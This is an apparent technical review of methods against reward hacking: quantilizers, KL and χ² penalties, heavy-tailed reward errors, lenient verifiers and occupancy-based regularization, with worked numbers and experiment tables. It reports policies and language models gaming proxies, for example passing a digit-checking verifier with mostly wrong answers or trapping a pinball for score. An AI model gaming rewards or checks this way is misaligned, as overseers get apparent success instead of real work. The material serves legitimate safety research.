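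Taylor also proved that no other policy earns more proxy reward under the same guarantee. Suppose the designers require the expected hidden cost to stay within 1/q times its nominal level, whatever the costs are. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. Every acceptable policy must therefore keep each action within this cap. The one with the highest proxy reward raises the best-scoring actions to the cap and drops the rest, as a quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because the KL penalty already keeps a policy near a safe one. The theorem suits designers who can specify a safe policy but know only that the hidden costs are never negative.

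The same discussion mentions a simple approximation, drawing N actions from π0 and taking the one with the highest proxy reward. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so it is at most N times as likely as under π0. Taking the best of ten therefore has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer, but it gets less proxy reward on average. Its choice beats about 91% of the nominal policy's actions on average, compared with 95% for the quantilizer.

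The guarantee covers only one choice, so the factors can multiply if the car quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose that a crash happens only if the car tailgates at three decisions in a row, and that the nominal policy makes each decision independently. The crash then has a probability of one in a million under π0 and one in a thousand under a 0.1-quantilizer, an increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. This problem arises for harms that need a combination of actions, but not for harms that add up from one decision to the next. Designers can keep the factor at 1/q by treating a whole journey's plan as a single action, but finding a good plan may then require sampling a very large number of complete nominal journeys.

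### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how the guarantee depends on the kind of mistake in the reward. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the nominal policy. He reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it.

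If the hidden part never exceeds some number c, a quantilizer guarantees that

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. With c = 0, the hidden part is a pure cost and this is Taylor's result. Even then, the guarantee doesn't imply that quantilizing is worthwhile. With k = 2, imitating the nominal policy loses at most 2 points to hidden costs, while a 0.1-quantilizer can lose 20. Only a gain of more than 18 points in proxy reward would make the quantilizer's guarantee the better one.

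Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden costs in the average. Suppose that half of the nominal policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. These cancel out on average, so the nominal policy looks harmless. If the proxy reward favours the costly half, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 100 points every time. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and costs are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the nominal policy π0 guarantees anything. MIRI describes a similar weakness in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

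If the hidden part is bounded below but not above, the proxy can overstate the true reward by at most a fixed amount. The best guarantee then comes from either maximising the proxy outright or imitating π0, depending on the values involved. A quantilizer between these extremes has a worse guarantee than the better of the two.

A strategy also loses all protection if it takes an action that π0 gives zero probability, since no evidence about π0 limits the harm from that action. Carey points out that this affects many methods for controllers that choose a number. When actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability, so a method that picks the action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation has no worst-case limit. The mixed policy in the steering example has the same problem, because it steers at an angle that the trusted controller would not have chosen.

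### Carey's three tests

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward was deliberately misleading.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the pure optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | Position to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Distance covered and time before falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
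| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

The nominal policy was human play, recorded in 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. He ran five random seeds.

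The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the pure optimiser in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat a network that had imitated all the recordings. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This pattern does not match the theory. The guarantee applied only to Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden part could only reduce the true reward. Hopper had no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to hop further, so the recordings with the highest proxy reward were good examples to copy. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from samples and only approximated the ideal distribution. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. The experiments support quantilizing as a protection against a bad reward, but provide little evidence that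 it improves on the trusted policy.

### How much a KL budget allows

A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the nominal policy π0, because it makes no action more than ten times as likely as π0 does. But a policy within 2.3 nats of π0 can make some actions far more than ten times as likely.

Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million under π0. A 0.1-quantilizer raises this to at most one in 100,000. A policy that causes the disaster 20% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π0, has a KL divergence of

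0.2 · ln(0.2/0.000001) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.999999) = 2.44 − 0.18 = 2.26 nats

so it fits within the same budget. The table compares the worst case for several budgets with that of a quantilizer whose maximum divergence is the same.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest disaster probability within the budget | Highest under the matching quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
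| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2.3 | 20% | 10 in a million |

The quantilizer caps the largest probability ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which grows slowly, so a ratio of 200,000 counts only about five times as much as a ratio of 10. To keep the probability of the disaster below one in 100,000, a KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which would rule out almost any useful learning.

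The learner would use its budget this way only if the proxy reward favoured the disaster, but the advantage doesn't have to be large. With a penalty weight of 0.1, scoring 1.25 points more than every other action multiplies an action's odds by exp(12.5), or about 270,000. That raises the probability of the disaster from one in a million to 21%.

A KL penalty provides a guarantee like the quantilizer's when the reward has a limited range. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, the tilting formula makes no action more than exp(R/λ) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. For R = 1, this factor is 10 at λ = 0.43 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, and at much lower weights the bound is too loose to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best penalised policy.

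### Rewards with extreme errors

Without a limit on the reward, even a very small KL divergence may restrain the proxy reward hardly at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for *heavy-tailed* rewards. A quantity U is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

exp(s·x) · P(U > x) grows without limit for every s > 0

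A normal distribution has a light tail, because extreme values quickly become almost impossible. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people are thousands of times richer than the average person.

The theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the nominal policy. In that case, for any proxy reward target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

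A *Pareto distribution* shows how this works. Suppose that under π0 the probability of a reward above t is t⁻² for every t above 1. The average reward is 2, and one action in 10,000 earns more than 100. Actions that earn more than t earn 2t on average. Now let a policy raise the frequency of these actions from 1/t² to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities, and otherwise behave like π0. These actions now contribute

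(c/t) · 2t = 2c

to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln(c·t)

For any fixed c, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the gain in reward stays at about 2c. Since c can be any number, the reward has no upper limit. In the table, c grows as the square root of t, so the reward rises while the divergence falls.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Average proxy reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
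|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 202 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,002 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,002 | 0.0027 |

The tilting formula divides by Z, the average of exp(r/λ) under π0. When the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every λ, so the formula does not define a policy, and no policy maximises the penalised objective.

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from π0 has almost the same true reward as π0, so practically all of its apparent gain is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Here the policy only fails to improve on π0, which is less serious than harm. But an earlier post on the result, *Catastrophic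 Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, warns that if the true reward is heavy-tailed too, its average could go to minus infinity. The failure would also be hard to notice. The policy in the last row of the table behaves just like the nominal one in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

### When errors are mild

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero.

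Suppose, for example, that under π0 the true reward and the error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Tilting raises the average of each by its variance divided by λ. At λ = 0.5, the average proxy reward rises by 20 points, of which 2 are real and 18 are error. Weakening the penalty still makes the policy better, even though most of the apparent improvement is false.

Independence between the proxy's error and the true reward is essential. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy matches it exactly except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. In that range, the proxy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of the true reward, so the proxy looks unbiased. But a very high proxy score is much more likely to come from an ordinary action with a large positive error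 than from an action with a high true reward. As the score required for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected actions falls back to zero, the same as under π0.

Errors and quality are probably dependent in real reward models. Other researchers have found that strong optimisation eventually lowers the quality of a language model's answers, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the reason.

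To find out how heavy the tails are in practice, they examined two open reward models for language, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the written texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

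The team then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In the Pareto example, by contrast, a policy can gain large rewards with very little divergence. The search result is reassuring about these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed.

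Kwa and colleagues also think training may not find the harmful policies, which are one family among many with high penalised reward. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing during training, which could allow the true reward to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap. They argue that under a cap the policy can make rare errors more extreme, which raises its proxy reward without using more of the cap, and that it gains more by giving up ordinary quality than by making those errors rarer.

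The risk is greater outside text scoring. The earlier post lists financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, and physics simulators, where exploiting a bug can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent rewarded for its wealth might try to hack its bank account to record an extremely large balance, even with a tiny chance of success.

### Remedies for extreme errors

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward, which restores the factor exp(R/λ). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes one such method for language models, called PAR. PAR replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that a person would prefer the answer to a reference answer, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. But a limit can itself make the reward wrong. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with a clipped reward gets the same reward for a large loss as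 for a ruinous one.

Designers can also replace KL divergence with a stricter distance. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π0(a) · ( π(a)/π0(a) )^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1. As α grows, large ratios count for more, and in the limit only the largest ratio matters, as with a quantilizer. Order 2 corresponds to the χ² divergence, which is used in a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for any order above 1, a fixed budget limits the proxy reward if its tails are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that they shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This class includes many heavy-tailed distributions, but not the Pareto. For the Pareto example above, an order greater than 2 is enough to limit the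 proxy reward.

These distances limit how far errors can inflate the reward, but they don't ensure that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, selecting only actions with extremely high proxy reward gives no more true reward than π0. The same applies to a quantilizer with a very small q. The limit on its hidden harm still holds, but the actions it selects score highly mostly because of error.

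Other methods address the accuracy of the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on a standard proxy reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. The paper then trains a reward model that avoids overrating unfamiliar answers, and finds that the penalty is no longer necessary with this reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the language model barely affect the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and stopped models from exploiting an automated judge's weaknesses.

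### A verifier that accepts wrong answers

A reward can also be wrong without being extreme. Many developers train language models on mathematics and programming with a *verifier*, a program that gives an answer 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. They call an accepted incorrect answer a *hack*.

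Suppose the original model gives correct answers 10% of the time, hacks 5% and rejected answers 85%. The tilting formula implies that, at λ = 0.1, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of every accepted answer relative to any rejected one by exp(10). Correct answers rise to about 67%, but hacks also rise to about 33%. The penalty preserves the original two-to-one ratio of correct answers to hacks because both earn the same reward.

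Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how far hacking can increase. Let training start from the nominal policy and follow the exact gradient of the penalised objective. If the verifier accepts a share p of answers at the start, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/λ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack then changes by at most

√( (1 − p)/(2λ) )

With p = 0.5 and λ = 10, the limit on the change is 16 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

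The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer 60% of the time and a hack 40% of the time, and training has so far moved these to 80% and 20%. If the verifier accepts both answers, they earn the same reward, so the penalty pulls the model back to 60% and 40%, doubling the rate of hacking. Moya and colleagues prove that this can happen with a related penalty on the ratio between two answers.

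They also prove a more general limit. Suppose two kinds of program both pass the tests. In one possible world, the first kind is correct and the second is a hack, while in another the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same records and the penalty has the same effect. An update that makes the second kind rarer removes hacks in one world and correct answers in the other. Therefore, no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, even if it adds a penalty for departing from a fixed reference.

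The theorem concerns people who know nothing about which accepted answers are correct, whereas someone who trusts the nominal policy π0 has some relevant knowledge. If π0 almost never hacks and the learned policy stays close enough to it, the learned policy rarely hacks either. The strength of that assurance depends on the evidence about π0.

The team tested their analysis on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The exact penalised optimum would have preserved the starting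 ratio of correct answers to hacks, so a penalty that worked as the formula describes would have prevented most of the decline in correct answers but still left a large share of hacks.

Moya and colleagues then added *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction makes the hacks found by audits less likely, and leaves out any part of the update that would slow the growth in accepted answers. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% of the test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when audits covered a random quarter. Audits were easy and always accurate in this task because a program can check every digit. In tasks where correctness is harder to establish, incomplete or mistaken audits would weaken the correction.

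## Penalising the states reached instead of the actions taken

Most of the penalties so far compare what two policies do in the same state. In a long task, a policy can stay close to the nominal one at every step and still end up in states that the nominal policy would hardly ever reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore proposed penalising differences in the states the two policies reach. They proved that this penalty gives a guarantee about the true reward that a penalty on actions cannot give in general.

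### How small changes in dose add up

Laidlaw and colleagues use the example of an insulin pump controller, tested on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritises the cost of insulin. They plot a learned policy whose doses are usually only slightly lower than the nominal policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels under this policy are far outside the healthy range.

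A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each reduced dose leaves glucose 1 mg/dL higher than the nominal dose would have, and that the body removes 1% of the accumulated excess before the next dose. The excess is 1 mg/dL after one dose and about 63 mg/dL after a hundred, and it levels off at 100 mg/dL. A patient who would have had a healthy level of 120 ends up at 220. The penalty on actions is just as small for the hundredth dose as for the first, because it depends only on how far each dose is from the nominal one.

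### Occupancy measures and χ² divergence

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later moments counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying a policy's return by the same factor gives the average reward under its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward, including one that nobody has written down.

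To compare the learned policy's occupancy measure μ with the nominal policy's μ0, Laidlaw and colleagues use the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence):

χ²(μ ‖ μ0) = Σ (μ − μ0)² / μ0

Suppose the patient's glucose is healthy 90% of the time under the nominal policy, high 9% of the time and dangerously high 1% of the time. Under the learned policy, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The three terms are 0.10, 0.28 and 1.96, so the divergence is 2.34. The dangerous range's share changes least, but it contributes more than four fifths of the total because the nominal policy so rarely lets glucose rise that high.

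χ² divergence is much stricter than KL divergence about rare events. In the earlier example, the KL budget that matched a 0.1-quantilizer allowed a one-in-a-million disaster to happen 20% of the time. The matching χ² limit is 9, and a policy within it can raise the probability of the disaster to at most 0.3%. That is still 300 times what the quantilizer itself allows.

### What makes a reward a reasonable proxy

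Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward under the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, the designers want short commutes and reward high average speed, because the two usually occur together among human drivers.

Formally, let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, and sample state–action pairs as often as the nominal policy visits them. The proxy is *r-correlated* if the ordinary correlation coefficient between R̃ and R over these pairs is r, with r > 0. A learned reward model meets this definition if it predicts the true reward well on the nominal policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error is 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

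Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the nominal policy. In the traffic simulator, a learned car stops permanently on the slip road. Average speed rises because motorway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars, but the drivers behind the stationary car remain stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation among human drivers gives no information about it. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the nominal policy doesn't visit. By contrast, an earlier definition that Laidlaw and colleagues discuss counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward.

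### A lower bound on the true improvement

The main theorem concerns any policy that never enters a state–action pair the nominal policy never visits. It guarantees that

(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ]

Both gains are relative to the nominal policy. σ_R and σ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. Dividing by them puts the two rewards on a common scale. The last term is the part of the proxy gain that could be false. It grows with the distance √χ² and is zero when the correlation is perfect.

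The proof first standardises each reward by subtracting its average under the nominal policy and dividing by its standard deviation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error, which has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²) under the nominal policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise any quantity's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the nominal policy. The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus √(1 − r²)·√χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

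Multiplying the right-hand side by r·σ and dropping the terms that do not depend on the learned policy gives the objective for training:

J(π, R̃) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

Suppose σ = 2 and r = 0.6. Then λ = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the penalty for a policy with a χ² divergence of 0.25 is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the policy raises the proxy reward by 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least (0.45 − 0.40)/0.6 = 0.08 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy reward by 0.7, the bound is −0.08, so the true reward may have fallen.

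The guarantee is hard to obtain when the proxy is weak. By the same inequality, no policy at this distance can raise the proxy reward by more than σ·√χ², which is 1 point here. With r = 0.6, a policy must achieve at least 80% of that limit before the theorem guarantees any improvement. The figure is 44% for r = 0.9 and 95% for r = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there are tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Maximising the bound is still safe in such a task, because the resulting policy is no worse than the nominal one.

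Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case. If g is the proxy gain divided by σ, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

For the policy that gained 0.9, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.083 to 0.096. Both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, so the exact bound doesn't certify any additional policies, but it can rank policies differently.

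The theorem also requires both rewards to have finite variance under the nominal policy, which excludes some heavy-tailed rewards, such as the Pareto example in the previous section.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a companion result about penalties on action probabilities. It covers any increasing function of the average per-decision *f-divergence*, a family that includes KL, χ² and total variation. For each such penalty, there is a task with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy scores higher than the nominal policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

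The proof uses a task with four states, described here with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Under any policy, the machine spends three quarters of its time in two states where the proxy and true rewards agree. It spends the remaining quarter in either a good state, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, or a bad state, with the signs reversed. The machine can slip from the good state into the bad one but cannot return. The nominal policy slips with a probability of 1% at each decision and spends 12.5% of its time in each of the good and bad states.

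Suppose a learned policy slips with a probability of 2%. The bad state's share rises to 16.7%, so the true reward falls by 0.083 and the proxy reward rises by 0.083. The theorem's weight for this task is 0.87. The penalty on the occupancy measures is 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the change lowers the learner's penalised reward. The same formula applied to the action probabilities gives a penalty of only 0.025, so the harmful policy scores higher than the trusted one. If γ is closer to 1 and the slipping probabilities shrink in proportion, the penalty on actions falls towards zero, but the bad state's share still rises by about a third.

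Penalties on actions can still be useful despite this theorem. In the theorem, the task is chosen to defeat a penalty that is already fixed, whereas a designer can raise the weight for a known task. The discounted sum of the KL divergence over all future decisions is also at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. A heavy enough penalty on actions therefore restrains the states reached, but it also discourages changes in action that would barely affect those states.

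### Estimating the distance with a second network

A program can look up how probable an action is under each policy. It can't look up how often a policy visits a state, because that depends on how the world responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' data apart. Their algorithm, *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), repeats five steps:

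1. Run the learned and the nominal policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to guess which policy produced each state–action pair.
3. Convert its guesses into estimates of the ratio μ/μ0.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)·(μ/μ0 − 1) from the reward for each pair that the learned policy visited.
5. Update the learned policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

Suppose a combination of glucose level and dose makes up 4% of the learned policy's data and 1% of the nominal policy's. The best estimate of the probability that the learned policy produced it is then 80%, which gives odds of 4 to 1, the ratio the program needs. If λ and √χ² are equal, the penalty for each visit is 3 points. Combinations that the learned policy visits less often than the nominal one get a small bonus. The average of μ/μ0 − 1 over the learned policy's data is the estimate of χ².

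The insulin controller now receives a penalty whenever glucose is high. PPO attributes later rewards and penalties to earlier actions, so the controller learns to avoid the small dose reductions that lead to high glucose.

In a test on the glucose task, the discriminator's estimates were close to the exact ratios. But χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so a few extreme estimates can destabilise training. ORPO therefore limits how much it adjusts each reward, and discards the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without the limit on reward adjustments, training failed with numerical errors. However, that limit makes the penalty for entering a state that the nominal policy never visits finite, while the theorem requires it to be infinite.

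### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on the insulin and traffic tasks and three others. In a pandemic simulator, the controller sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato appear watered. The last task is to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

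The nominal insulin policy imitates a PID controller, the traffic policy imitates a standard model of human driving, and the pandemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19. The tomato policy was trained on the true reward, and 10% of its actions were then made random. The language model's nominal policy learned from example answers.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight tested for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

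| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
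| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every task. Penalising states and actions together did better than penalising actions alone in all four tasks where the two differ. The contrast is clearest for glucose, where none of the penalties on actions improved on the nominal policy, while the χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between that policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, the KL penalty on actions closed 70% of the gap and the occupancy penalty closed 84%.

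The pandemic results are much weaker. The best penalised policy used a KL penalty on states alone and scored −10.24, which closes only about a fifth of the gap to −2.65. The theorem compares the learned policy only with the nominal one, so it does not guarantee getting near the best policy unless the nominal policy is already near it. A strategy much better than those in the nominal policy's data may be too far away to reach.

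For the language model, the choice between χ² and KL matters more than the choice between states and actions. Any χ² weight from 0.0008 to 0.08 improved on the nominal policy, but of the KL weights tested, only 0.025 and 0.08 did. With each method's best weight, a separate AI judge preferred the χ²-trained models to the nominal one in 52% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the seed. For the KL-trained models the range was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. These improvements are small, and the larger reward model is also a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that strong optimisation could exploit it too.

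### The weight and the missing correlation

The suggested weight depends on r, and calculating r requires the true reward, which designers lack. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues call this "infeasible in practice" and note that nobody has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown. (Designers could estimate it from a sample of cases with known true rewards.)

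The choice matters a great deal. These are Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose results for the χ² penalty on states and actions, in thousands, with a nominal score of −72.6:

| λ/σ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −164.0 | −127.0 | −93.3 | −55.2 | −47.5 | −50.9 | −113.3 |

Only three of the seven weights beat the nominal policy. The traffic task was even more sensitive to the weight, and cutting the best weight to a quarter of its value lowered the score from −1.15 to −54.35.

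In theory, a weight equal to σ is large enough for any positive correlation, so a policy that maximised the penalised objective would do at least as well as the nominal policy. The policy in the last column did much worse, which suggests that training did not fully maximise the objective or that the estimated distance was inaccurate. The proof assumes the ideal objective is maximised, so it does not yet guarantee how well a trained controller will perform.

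Liu and colleagues found one such weakness in ORPO, which updates its discriminator only a few times per round. The discriminator's estimates are therefore poor, and the learned policy still visits some state–action pairs that the nominal policy never reaches. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made those visits rarer. It also raised the true reward in the pandemic and glucose tasks but lowered it in the traffic and tomato tasks.

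Their reruns also suggest that ORPO's results are fragile. In the pandemic task, ORPO scored −12.84, below the nominal policy's −12.01. In the tomato task, the true reward was below 1 for all nine weights they tried between 0.021 and 0.050, compared with 5.96 for the nominal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 and 8.0 for two weights in that range. The outcome evidently depends on implementation details as well as the weight.

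Liu and colleagues' own method trains against the worst true reward consistent with a given r. They chose the r with the best worst-case score, which can be computed without knowing the true reward. On the actual true reward, the method roughly matched ORPO, scoring −48.2 against ORPO's −49.7 on glucose and 8.24 against 9.10 on tomatoes. It did much better than ORPO in the worst case. The method is also sensitive to r. Its tomato score fell from 8.24 at r = 0.4 to 0.13 at r = 0.1 and 0.37 at r = 0.9.

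### When no single weight works

Even a designer who could see the true reward might find no suitable weight. A penalty has to be weak enough for a good policy to beat the nominal one, and strong enough for the good policy to beat one that hacks the reward. Let J be each policy's proxy return and D its distance from the nominal policy. If the hacking policy is farther away than the good one, the two conditions are

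λ < (J_good − J_nominal) / D_good

λ > (J_hack − J_good) / (D_hack − D_good)

Suppose the nominal, good and hacking policies have proxy returns of 10, 14 and 30, and the good policy is at distance 2 from the nominal one. For the good policy to score highest after the penalty, λ must be below 2, so that it beats the nominal policy, and large enough that it beats the hacking policy. If the hacking policy is at distance 3, the second condition requires λ to be above 16, so no λ works. If it is at distance 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 works. The penalty can make the good policy score highest only if hacking takes the learner much farther from the nominal policy than doing the task well does.

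Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this holds in four grid worlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a safe policy in a version of the task without the hack, a hacking policy on the proxy reward and a good policy on the true reward. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a suitable λ existed. Each policy either chose actions with higher estimated values more often ("soft"), or took the action with the highest estimated value except for an occasional random one ("greedy").

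| Choice of actions | Distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Greedy | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the task with rocks and diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, and no weight on the penalty worked. The results for the other tasks depend heavily on how the policies choose their actions, because that changes the distances between the policies.

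The zeros suggest that an occupancy penalty often cannot stop hacking without also losing the best legitimate behaviour. They don't show that the penalty achieves nothing, because the comparison covers only three ready-made policies per seed. ORPO might have found a fourth that was better than the safe policy but worse than the good one.

Opryshko and colleagues' alternative is to screen the experiences the learner trains on. When a new experience earns a surprising reward, the program forecasts two versions of the learner, one trained with that experience and one without it. It scores both using its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward.

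The method needs no nominal policy during training, but it needs initial data free of hacking. In the grid worlds, the team obtained these data by removing the opportunity to hack, which requires knowing what the hack is. The tomato task also needed a model of the world whose predictions were not distorted by the false appearance. If the initial estimate already assigns a high value to a hack, the screening will not exclude it.

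### From chatbots to agents

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, because the state is the prompt and the model has no influence over which prompts people send. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence, and Moya and colleagues observe that with fixed prompts, the KL divergence between replies equals the KL divergence between prompt–reply pairs. For KL, the equivalence also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text.

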